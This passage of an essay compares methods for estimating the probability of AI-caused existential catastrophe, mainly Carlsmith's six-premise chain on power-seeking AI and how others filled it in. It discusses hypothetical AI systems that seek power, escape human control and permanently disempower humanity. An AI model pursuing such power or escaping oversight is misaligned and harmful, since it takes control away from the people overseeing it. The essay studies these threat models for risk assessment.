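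The AI Impacts list gives ten arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, but no matching list of ways in which the transition to it might go well. Its counterarguments only partly make up for this, since most of them give reasons to doubt an argument without describing what would happen instead. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail and unpacking the alternative to the hypothesis under study. A forecaster who uses the ten arguments could therefore describe, in equal detail, routes to a good outcome such as a series of small accidents that leads to effective regulation, or control methods that improve along with the systems. This does not guarantee the right level of detail, but it stops one side from gaining support merely because its list is longer.

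### Asking about both hypotheses

The next step is to give each item a weight. I. J. Good's weight of evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The safest way to get that ratio is to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the catastrophe were going to happen, and how likely the same evidence would be if it were not.

People tend to ask only how often a consideration would hold if catastrophe occurred, and not how often it would hold otherwise. For example, developers do not understand the mechanisms inside their systems. Someone might imagine 100 worlds that end in an AI catastrophe and decide that developers lacked this understanding in 90 of them. This is only weak evidence of danger if developers also lacked it in 60 of 100 worlds that avoid catastrophe, because the ratio is then 90/60, or 1.5, which raises a prior of 1% to about 1.5%.

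The answer to the second question also limits how large the ratio can be. Because no probability can exceed 1, a likelihood ratio can't be larger than 1 divided by the probability of the evidence in a world without catastrophe. Ana gave a ratio of 6 to the fact that developers are trying to build superhuman systems, so she must think there was at most a one in six chance that they would try this in a world that avoids catastrophe. If she thinks the chance was one in two, her ratio can't be more than 2. Replacing her 6 with 2 would lower her final estimate from 19.5% to about 7.5%.

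Ana's answers should also make sense for evidence that did not turn up. She gave a ratio of 4 to the lack of a proven method of control, perhaps because she thought such a method would be missing in 96% of the worlds heading for catastrophe and in 24% of the others. This implies that somebody would have found a proven method by now in 76% of the worlds that avoid catastrophe. If that seems far too high, the ratio of 4 is too high as well.

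These questions are harder to answer for arguments than for events. "Humans dominate other species because of their abilities" describes a fact people have known for centuries, and it is hard to imagine what they would have believed without it. For an abstract argument, the forecaster can instead ask how likely the argument would be to survive serious criticism if its conclusion were true, and how likely if its conclusion were false. A plausible argument with several untested steps might survive fairly often in both cases, which would make its ratio close to 1. The answer depends partly on how reliable the forecaster thinks such arguments are, so this method will not remove the difference between the sceptical and concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project, but it does show where that difference enters the calculation.

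### Arguments that share a premise

Even well-judged ratios give the wrong answer if the forecaster multiplies them when the arguments are not independent. Suppose someone starts at 1% and finds three arguments, each with a ratio of 4 when considered alone. If the arguments are independent, the combined ratio is 64 and the probability rises to about 39%. But if two of them rest entirely on the same premise, for example that AI systems will come to outperform people at almost everything, the second adds no evidence to the first. The combined ratio is then only 16, and the probability is about 14%.

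Most overlaps are partial. In Good's terms, the rule for combining two pieces of evidence is:

weight of E₁ and E₂ together = weight of E₁ + weight of E₂ given E₁

The last term is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities that both assume E₁ is known. For the two overlapping arguments, this term could be anywhere from zero to the full weight.

| Ratio of the overlapping argument, given the other | Combined ratio of all three | Probability, from a 1% prior |
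|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent) | 64 | 39% |
| 2 (partial overlap) | 32 | 24% |
| 1 (complete overlap) | 16 | 14% |

AI Impacts warns of this problem in a footnote. The ten items are meant to be different lines of reasoning, but they often are not based on independent evidence or separate scenarios, and some apply different concepts to the same path to catastrophe. The first four all depend on AI surpassing humans in some way or changing the world too fast for them. All of these except the argument about speed could fail together if AI systems turned out to be much less capable than people expect.

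The possible error grows quickly with the length of the list. A reader who gives each of the ten arguments a modest ratio of 2 and multiplies them reaches a combined ratio of 1,024, which raises a 1% prior to about 91%. Hardly anyone who finds ten arguments mildly persuasive is that confident in the conclusion, and they shouldn't be, partly because the arguments overlap.

One remedy is to group the arguments by shared premise and give each group a single ratio. The first four might form one group, and "human non-alignment" and "catastrophic tools" another, since both are about what people may do with AI. The forecaster has to judge a new ratio for each group, because if every group automatically received a ratio of 2, the result would still depend on how the list was divided. Five groups would give 24% and six would give 39%.

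The other remedy is to take the items in order and assess each one as if the earlier ones were known. This follows Good's rule exactly, but it becomes difficult towards the end of a long list, where the forecaster must judge the tenth argument given nine others. The two remedies work well together when the forecaster groups the items first and then judges each group given the groups before it.

Expert opinion should come last in such an order. One AI Impacts reader was surprised that it ranked so low. Another replied that AI experts had a poor forecasting record, and a third accepted that their opinion was some evidence but pointed out that it is not what makes AI dangerous. Experts presumably reached their figures partly by considering arguments like the other nine, so someone who has already weighed those arguments should count only what the experts' agreement adds, such as evidence that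 they know facts the reader does not. Someone who has not looked at the arguments may reasonably give expert opinion most of the weight.

Dependence can also make two considerations stronger together than they are separately. An AI system poses little threat unless it is both competent and has harmful goals. Learning that future systems will have both properties would therefore raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk by more than the two separate weights imply. Grouping the considerations helps here too, because the forecaster can judge their combined effect directly.

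### Equal weights

Because people find weights so hard to judge, one option is to weight all the considerations equally. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave a well-known defence of this method in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The method is to choose a few relevant variables, decide whether a high value of each is a good or bad sign, put them all on a common scale, and add them up.

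In one of his examples, Dawes tried to predict how the faculty of a psychology department would later rate its graduate students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's undergraduate college had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with only 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgements. When researchers fitted the weights statistically on one part of the data and tested them on another, the correlation was 0.38. Fitted weights can pick up chance patterns in the sample, which equal weights cannot. Where there was more data, as with a large set of psychiatric patients, fitted weights did better than equal weights.

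These results suggest that people are better at choosing relevant variables than at combining them. But Dawes could discover this only because he knew how the students had later done. He needed those outcomes to confirm that the variables predicted success in the expected direction, and to measure how closely the sums correlated with it.

A correlation also measures how well a score ranks many cases, but it doesn't show what probability goes with a given score. This did not matter to an admissions committee choosing the best of several applicants. A forecaster of existential catastrophe has only one future to score, and needs to know what probability corresponds to that score.

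Three of Ana and Ben's four considerations raise the risk and one lowers it, so with equal weights the score is plus two. If the three each have a likelihood ratio of 5/4 and the other has 4/5, a 1% prior rises to about 1.6%. With ratios of 2 and 1/2 it rises to 3.9%, and with 4 and 1/4, to 13.9%. Equal weighting removes the disagreement over which consideration matters most, but it doesn't determine how much each one matters. If there were thousands of past cases, a forecaster could look up how often a score of plus two led to catastrophe.

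Equal weights can still serve as a check. If an estimate falls sharply when a forecaster gives every consideration the same modest ratio, most of the estimate came from one or two large weights, which are the ones to re-examine.

### Evidence against competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have a method that avoids numerical weights, called the analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well can't help the analyst choose between them, so the analyst removes it. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, regardless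 of how much evidence supports it, then checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items and lists future observations that would change it.

The table has an advantage for thinking about AI risk because it makes the analyst consider each piece of evidence under every hypothesis. A likelihood ratio similarly requires asking how probable the evidence is under each of two hypotheses. American and British government handbooks recommend the method, but *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) found little earlier research on whether it works.

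The researchers tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, had a half-day of training in the method and then used it. The others used whatever approach they liked. Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a randomly captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts had 12 items of information about the man, such as the language he spoke, and were told how common each item was in each tribe. The researchers calculated, using Bayes' rule and treating the items as independent, that he had a 46% chance of belonging to the Conda, the tribe with 30% of the population. The largest tribe was the second most likely, at 31%.

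The trained analysts chose the Conda 36% of the time and the untrained ones 33%, a difference well within chance. More of the trained analysts identified all the relevant evidence (92% against 68%) and considered how well each item distinguished between the tribes (80% against 32%). But only 12% used the population shares, compared with 52% of the untrained group.

That omission was a serious problem in this puzzle. Calculating back from the published probabilities shows that the 12 items fitted the smallest tribe, the Acanda, about as well as they fitted the Conda. The Conda were more probable because there were six times as many of them. The method has no place for such a starting probability, so a forecaster who used it for AI risk would have to add one separately.

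Many of the analysts did not follow the method, so the experiment was partly a test of how they applied it. Only five of the 25 trained analysts relied solely on the evidence against each hypothesis, as the rules require, and only one scored the evidence consistently throughout. Nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own tables. Dhami and colleagues therefore cannot say how well an analyst who followed the method fully would have done. The training did not improve the probabilities that the analysts gave in the same experiment, which Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) examine in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*.

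Britain's Defence Intelligence uses a variant that comes closer to a likelihood ratio. Under its manual, analysts estimate how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, convert each estimate into a score from 0 to 4, and add up the scores. The conversion loses information because every probability below 10% scores 0. Evidence with a probability of 8% under one hypothesis and 0.8% under another would not favor either, even though its likelihood ratio is 10. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead would avoid this.

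The original method's count of contradictions would also tend to produce a tie on AI risk, because hardly anything observed so far is inconsistent with either a catastrophe by 2100 or avoiding one. Ties were common even in the tribe puzzle, where 80% of the trained analysts ranked at least two tribes equal, compared with 19% of the untrained analysts whose rankings the researchers could assess.

### Separate lines of evidence on the climate

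Climate scientists have combined weighted evidence under much better conditions to estimate climate sensitivity, the long-term warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Nobody can observe it directly today, but it has a definite value, and scientists will gradually learn more about it as warming continues.

Sherwood and 24 colleagues estimated climate sensitivity in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020). Their three main lines of evidence were the physical processes that amplify or dampen warming, such as changes in clouds, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climate of the distant past, including the most recent ice age. For each line, they worked out how probable the evidence would be at different values of climate sensitivity. They multiplied these likelihoods, as a forecaster would multiply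 ratios for an event.

They put a 66% probability on a sensitivity between 2.6°C and 3.9°C and a 90% probability on one between 2.3°C and 4.7°C, with a median of 3.1°C. All three lines of evidence made a value below 2°C hard to believe, and ice age temperatures were strong evidence against anything above 4.5°C.

The narrow range depended on the lines of evidence being largely independent. Sherwood and colleagues had better grounds for assuming this than anyone has for the ten arguments about AI, since ice-age temperatures and modern observations of clouds come from different measurements. The three lines still had some overlap, because they all relied on estimates of how much extra heat a doubling of carbon dioxide would trap. The team considered how the lines might share errors and recalculated the result under different assumptions, including changing the priors and removing individual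 lines. In these tests, the 66% range stayed within 2.3–4.5°C and the 90% range within 2.0–5.7°C.

In *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence* (2022), the independent researcher Nicholas Lewis challenged Sherwood and colleagues' assessment. He kept its basic equations but chose the prior by a different method, corrected what he considered an error in how the likelihoods were calculated, and replaced some input values with ones he thought better supported. His median was 2.16°C, with a 66% range of 1.75–2.7°C, which barely overlaps with the original range. Most of the drop came from the new inputs. So experienced people can disagree widely about weights even when they have measurements, a physical theory and mostly independent evidence. But because Sherwood and colleagues described their equations and inputs in enough detail for Lewis to change them separately, other scientists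 can check which of his changes matter and whether the evidence supports them.

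## Building an estimate from a chain of steps

The climate scientists had measurements to put into their equations. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have none for the event itself, but some of them still write down a model whose inputs other people can change. The simplest model of this kind is a chain. The forecaster divides the path to the event into steps, estimates the probability of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. For three steps:

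P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This rule holds for any three events. An estimate built on it can still be wrong, because people may misjudge the probabilities or overlook other ways the outcome could happen.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applied the method to one kind of disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith was working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. His chain has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

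| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
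| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, for example more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He needs the last premise because he follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Someone who expected AI systems to create a good future after taking over could accept the first five premises and reject the last. The chain leaves out catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, so the 5% does not cover all existential risk from AI.

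The two 40% estimates lower the total most. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a capable system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet. That might be much easier, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. On the fifth premise, he notes that $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the loss of all human power. A disaster on the smaller scale might frighten governments into acting.

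Modest changes to every input can produce a large change in the result. Raising each of the six probabilities by a fifth, capped at 100%, gives about 13%. Lowering each by a fifth gives about 1.3%. Few people could say with confidence that a premise's probability was 65% rather than 78%, yet doubts of that size across all six allow a tenfold difference in the total. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

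In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. Expecting powerful AI to arrive sooner could not easily explain the whole rise. Even if the first two premises were certain, the product would be only 9.9% with the other four unchanged. Unless he had become almost sure of both, he must also have raised his probability for at least one of the later premises.

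### What other people put into the chain

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021, since updated) covers twelve reviewers who agreed to make their comments public, two of them anonymously. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters. They first answered alone, then questioned each other on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. They gave their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The table compares them, in percentages, with his own figures and those of five of the earlier reviewers.

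| | Feasible | Incentives | Hard to align | Major harm | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
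| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |

A chain makes it easy to swap inputs one at a time, as Ana did with Ben's ratios. Kokotajlo's product is about 108 times Garfinkel's. On a logarithmic scale, the difficulty of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) accounts for about a third of that gap, the loss of human power for a quarter, and the feasibility of powerful AI for a fifth. Kokotajlo and Garfinkel hardly differ over incentives. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that do not seek power. Kokotajlo expected that the necessary warnings would not come or that the response to them would be inadequate.

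Thorstad's estimate is far below the others in the table because of two inputs, 0.1% and 0.5%, which together divide his total by 200,000. He wanted a stronger positive case for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that humanity would lose power permanently.

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for each of the first three premises, although their overall estimate was lower, at 1% compared with his 5%. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives about 10% for the superforecasters and 13.5% for Carlsmith, so they nearly agree on the chance that AI systems will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. They disagree about how likely such harm is to lead to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith puts the chance at 38%, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2%.

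Part of this gap may reflect disagreement about ethics rather than AI. Carlsmith gave the last premise 95%, while the superforecasters gave it 40%. He regards that premise as largely a question of ethics, and was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. He lowered his estimate somewhat after seeing their results, though most of the arguments he had read in their reviews didn't persuade him. He also suspected that much depended on "how much weight do you give to various considerations", which people may find hard to put into written arguments.

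### Whether long chains understate the risk

Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% is well above the 44% that his inputs give. He was one of several reviewers who suspected that the six-step format makes catastrophe look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky named this suspected error in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*. His example was from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate, and gave him a 2% chance. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination the following year, which doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky thought the format had led Silver to estimate too low a chance.

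A forecaster can go wrong by forgetting that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's view that Silver was probably judging Trump's chances at the later stages as they looked in August. Silver should have imagined how he would see Trump, and the world, after Trump had won the early contests.

Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe needs three steps. Each has a 90% chance if developers and governments are reckless and a 10% chance if they are careful, and both cases are equally likely. Taken alone, each step has a probability of 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the first step would be evidence of recklessness, so once it has happened, the second has a probability of 82%, and after both, the third has a probability of 89%. The correct answer is therefore 50% × 82% × 89%, or about 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

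People may also avoid high probabilities because they have learned to fear overconfidence. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* returns to Trump in late March 2016, when prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination. That corresponds to something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the party convention if he did. Anyone who went lower than 90% because it sounded rash by itself would end up below the market. The effect is larger in a longer chain. If ten steps each have a true probability of 95%, the chance that they all happen is 60%, but a forecaster who never goes above 80% for any step would put it at 11%.

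The remaining problem is that a chain describes only one path to catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives his second premise requires. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Lifland, whose estimate from the chain was 30%, put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

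Nate Soares made a more radical criticism in his review. He thought survival was the outcome that needed several things to go right, so the steps should describe how humanity survives. The choice matters for people who tend to give middling probabilities. Someone who gives each of five steps an 80% chance will put survival at 33% if the steps lead to survival, but will put catastrophe at 33% if they lead to catastrophe.

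The number of steps cannot explain most of Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith, though, because their results are 17 times apart even when both use three steps. Soares's estimate of more than 77% came from steps of 85%, 95% and 95%. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, and his probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% gave a total of 4.6%. When he reworded the premises as ways to avoid catastrophe, he got about a 95% chance of avoiding it. He did not claim that these versions removed the bias, because he had deliberately kept his answers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps.

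### Whether a vivid chain overstates it

A chain can also make a disaster seem more likely than it is. People often judge a detailed story more probable than the same story with fewer details, even though adding details can't make a story more probable. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith had a related doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". In his experience, such visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways nobody discussing them had considered. He also noted that his friends and colleagues were mostly people who worried about AI.

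Multiplication lowers the total with each added detail, so a chain overstates the risk only if the story leads people to set the probabilities of the steps too high. Tversky and Koehler's support theory suggests how this could happen, since people judge a possibility more likely when it is described in detail. A forecaster who spends three pages on how AI systems might escape control and one line on how people might stop them may well put the probability of escape too high. Carlsmith gave some space to the other side too, explaining, for example, that warning incidents and market pressure might prevent a trillion-dollar failure.

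Adding up routes to disaster can also exaggerate the risk. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests that the error that makes a product of many steps too low can make an estimate too high when any one of many events would be enough. Ten independent routes with a true probability of 1% each give a 9.6% chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. If a forecaster gives every route 5%, thinking that no reasonable person should go lower, the total is 40%.

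Careful questions can reduce some of these errors. Before judging Carlsmith's fourth premise, a forecaster can imagine that it is 2060 and the first three have come true, write down what probably led to that, and only then give a probability. This makes it harder to ignore shared causes. The forecaster also describes what would most likely happen next if the step failed, which gives a vivid story less of an advantage. But these questions cannot reveal a route that nobody has thought of, and forecasters may still be reluctant to go above 80%.

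Another check is to estimate the outcome directly and compare it with the product. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether their two answers differed, and in which direction. Their median overall estimate was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their medians for each step. The gap may reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, or only the use of medians. For example, if three people give two steps 40% and 90%, 90% and 40%, and 40% and 40%, the median for each step is 40%, and these medians multiply to 16%. The people's own products are 36%, 36% and 16%, with a median of 36%, so there is a gap even though nobody has made a mistake about their own beliefs.

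If the two answers differ, the direct estimate isn't necessarily better. Carlsmith points out that a single question can hide how many things would have to happen. A forecaster who finds a gap should look for its cause, such as a route to the outcome that the chain leaves out, or a step they judged without assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

### Uncertain inputs and skewed results

So far, each step has had a single probability, but most people are unsure of those probabilities. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, posted online in 2022 under the username Froolow, argued that this uncertainty changes the result. Bates had searched two forums for models of AI catastrophe with explicit steps and probabilities, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. So he asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts, to fill in a similar chain. His version dropped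 the 2070 deadline and covered the risk once advanced AI exists.

Multiplying typical answers gave about 18.7%. Bates then ran a simulation, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to study whether humans are alone in the universe. The computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the picks, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates got the headline figure of 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which means averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the average back to a probability.

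The results bunch near zero because a high probability for one step cannot make up for a very low probability for another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% does not raise the total. To see the effect on averages, suppose catastrophe needs two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%.

| First step | Second step | Chance of catastrophe |
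|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The four rows are equally likely. The median chance of catastrophe is 9%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 12.5%, and the ordinary mean is 25%. Someone who believes this table and has to give one probability should say 25%, because out of 400 worlds, with 100 in each row, catastrophe would happen in 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100. The median shows that most of the rows are fairly safe, but it does not reflect how dangerous the last one is.

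The main difficulty with the 1.6% is justifying a geometric mean over possible worlds. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a reader asked whether any meaning of probability would justify it. Another commenter replied that the geometric mean of odds is a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, though Ord had objected to it and there were exceptions. That defence applies to pooling different people's opinions, but the table describes one person's uncertainty, and hardly any of Bates's 5,000 combinations was anybody's opinion.

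The random picks also ignore the correlation between one person's answers to different premises. Kokotajlo gave high probabilities for nearly every premise, and someone who shares his outlook probably would too. If the two steps in the table always had the same probability, only the first and last rows would remain, and the mean would rise from 25% to 41%. Carlsmith had tried a similar simulation for his own chain. It narrowed his range of results, but he warned that it missed some of the correlations.

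Bates thought that researchers should try to find out whether the world is in one of the safer or one of the more dangerous rows. That advice does not depend on the 1.6%, and he did not want readers to focus on that figure. In his simulations, whether people could contain a misbehaving system was among the questions that best separated the safer rows from the more dangerous ones. His non-experts gave roughly even odds that people could, while his experts gave about one in four, the only large difference between the two groups. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed about this step. Three groups of people are not much evidence, but the pattern suggests that the stage after a serious failure deserves more study than its single line in the chain implies.

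### Networks with several routes and shared causes

A chain has no good place for a cause that affects several steps, or for a second route to the same outcome. A Bayesian network has both. It is a diagram in which each uncertain question is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the answer to the first directly affects the probability of the second. The nodes that point to a given node are its parents. Each node has a table with its probability for every combination of answers at its parents, and the probability of any complete set of answers is the product of the matching entries:

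P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × … × P(xₙ given its parents)

In the earlier example with three steps, recklessness would be a node with an arrow to each step. The forecaster enters 50% for recklessness, then enters the probability of each step as 90% with recklessness and 10% without it. The probability of all three steps is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%, the same as before. The network calculates the 82% and 89%, so the forecaster doesn't have to work them out in their head.

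Suppose instead that the three steps are separate routes, any one of which would cause a catastrophe. If they were independent, with a probability of 50% each, the chance of at least one happening would be 87.5%. With the shared cause, the chance is 63.5%, because the routes tend to succeed or fail together. So a forecaster who overlooks a shared cause understates the risk when disaster requires every step, and overstates it when disaster requires only one. This mistake can therefore produce both the error Yudkowsky complains about in chains and the opposite error in lists of routes.

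A network also makes an estimate easier to update. Suppose the major developers agree to strict outside inspections, and the forecaster thinks such an agreement is three times as likely if they are careful as if they are reckless. The probability of recklessness falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance of all three steps falls from 36.5% to 18.3%. With a chain, the forecaster would have to revise each step separately and might forget one.

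Shared causes also matter in a newer kind of model, which starts from the ways humanity might survive. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne in which a catastrophe has to get through several layers of protection. Safety engineers compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. If there are four independent layers and each has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of catastrophe is about 6%. Grossi argues that for someone with no reason to expect one outcome over another, the probability is higher than it first appears because of how the layers relate to each other. A shared cause could have this effect. For example, if a reckless world and a careful one were equally likely, and each layer failed with a probability of 90% in the first and 10% in the second, the probability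 of catastrophe would be about 33%.

Bates expected his survey figures to be replaced by better ones from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which set out to map how the disputed questions about advanced AI depend on one another. Such a map is harder to fill in than a chain. A yes-or-no question that depends directly on five others of the same kind needs 32 probabilities, many of them for combinations of circumstances that nobody has thought about before. Forecasters need fewer if they assume that each of the five affects the answer independently, but that assumption can be wrong for the same reasons as in a chain. The map also contains only the questions and links that its builders chose, so it can't correct for a route they left out or for the chance that the whole argument is unsound.

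## Weighing whole arguments and outlooks against each other

Carlsmith's six probabilities all assume that his chain is a sensible way to think about the danger. Someone who doubts this can't express the doubt by lowering one premise, because it concerns all six at once. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a formula for such doubts. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

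P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The result is a weighted average of the probability that the argument implies and the probability that the forecaster would give without it. The weights depend on the chance that the argument is sound. For example, an argument might imply a 50% chance of existential catastrophe, while the forecaster would otherwise say 0.5%.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Risk if sound, times that chance | Risk if unsound, times that chance | Total |
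|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.49% | 1.5% |

Two people can therefore agree on both the 50% and the 0.5% and still give estimates that differ by a factor of seven. The sceptical and concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project trusted theoretical arguments to different degrees, and their disagreement may have been much like this.

The formula can also be used to work out how confident a sceptic must be that the argument is unsound. If the argument implies 50% when it is sound, the total can't be lower than half the chance that it is sound. The median sceptic in that project ended at 0.12%. Someone who gives that figure and accepts the 50% must be at least 99.76% sure that the argument is unsound, which is a lot of confidence to have about a disputed argument. The sceptic may instead think that even a sound version of the argument implies much less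 than 50%, in which case the discussion should be about how much it implies.

A forecaster can easily count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment already includes his doubts about the reasons for expecting that difficulty, so a forecaster who adopts his figures should discount the result only for doubts about the framework as a whole. The fallback probability, which applies if the argument is unsound, has to cover every other route to catastrophe, because the conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

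Doubts about several arguments may also have a single source. Suppose again that Ben gives each of Ana's three worrying arguments a one in ten chance of being sound. If he doubts each for a separate reason, applying his doubts lowers her estimate from 19.5% to about 1.1%. If he doubts all three because of the style of reasoning they share, either all are sound or none is. Applying his doubt then gives a one in ten weight to her 19.5% and a nine in ten weight to the 0.5% from her remaining consideration, for a total of about 2.4%.

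### Very small probabilities and particle colliders

Ord and colleagues had much smaller probabilities in mind. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

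Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists considered whether it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. One analysis used evidence from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, and put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis reported.

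But a safety analysis can be wrong without a disaster following, so the added risk depends on the fallback probability, which is the chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed. If that chance were one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw would add three in a million to the annual risk, 1,500 times the reported limit. If it were one in a million, the addition would be three in a billion, about the same size as the limit. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what this probability should be.

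The analysis did turn out to have a serious flaw that experts had overlooked. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the previous figure.

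*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned even smaller probabilities at a conference, below 10⁻⁴⁰, for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. It is hard to see how any argument could be reliable enough to support such a number. As a rough guide to how often published research is seriously flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get.

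*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the probabilities that people give for an AI disaster as "very far from tiny". A one in a thousand chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%, so only large doubts about the reasoning behind it matter. Such doubts usually lower a high estimate, but allowing for error raises a very low one. The most confident sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' project gave a probability of 0.0001%. If there were a 1% chance that this person's reasoning was flawed, and the risk in that case were 1%, the estimate would rise to about 0.01%, a hundred times higher.

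### One chain or many perspectives

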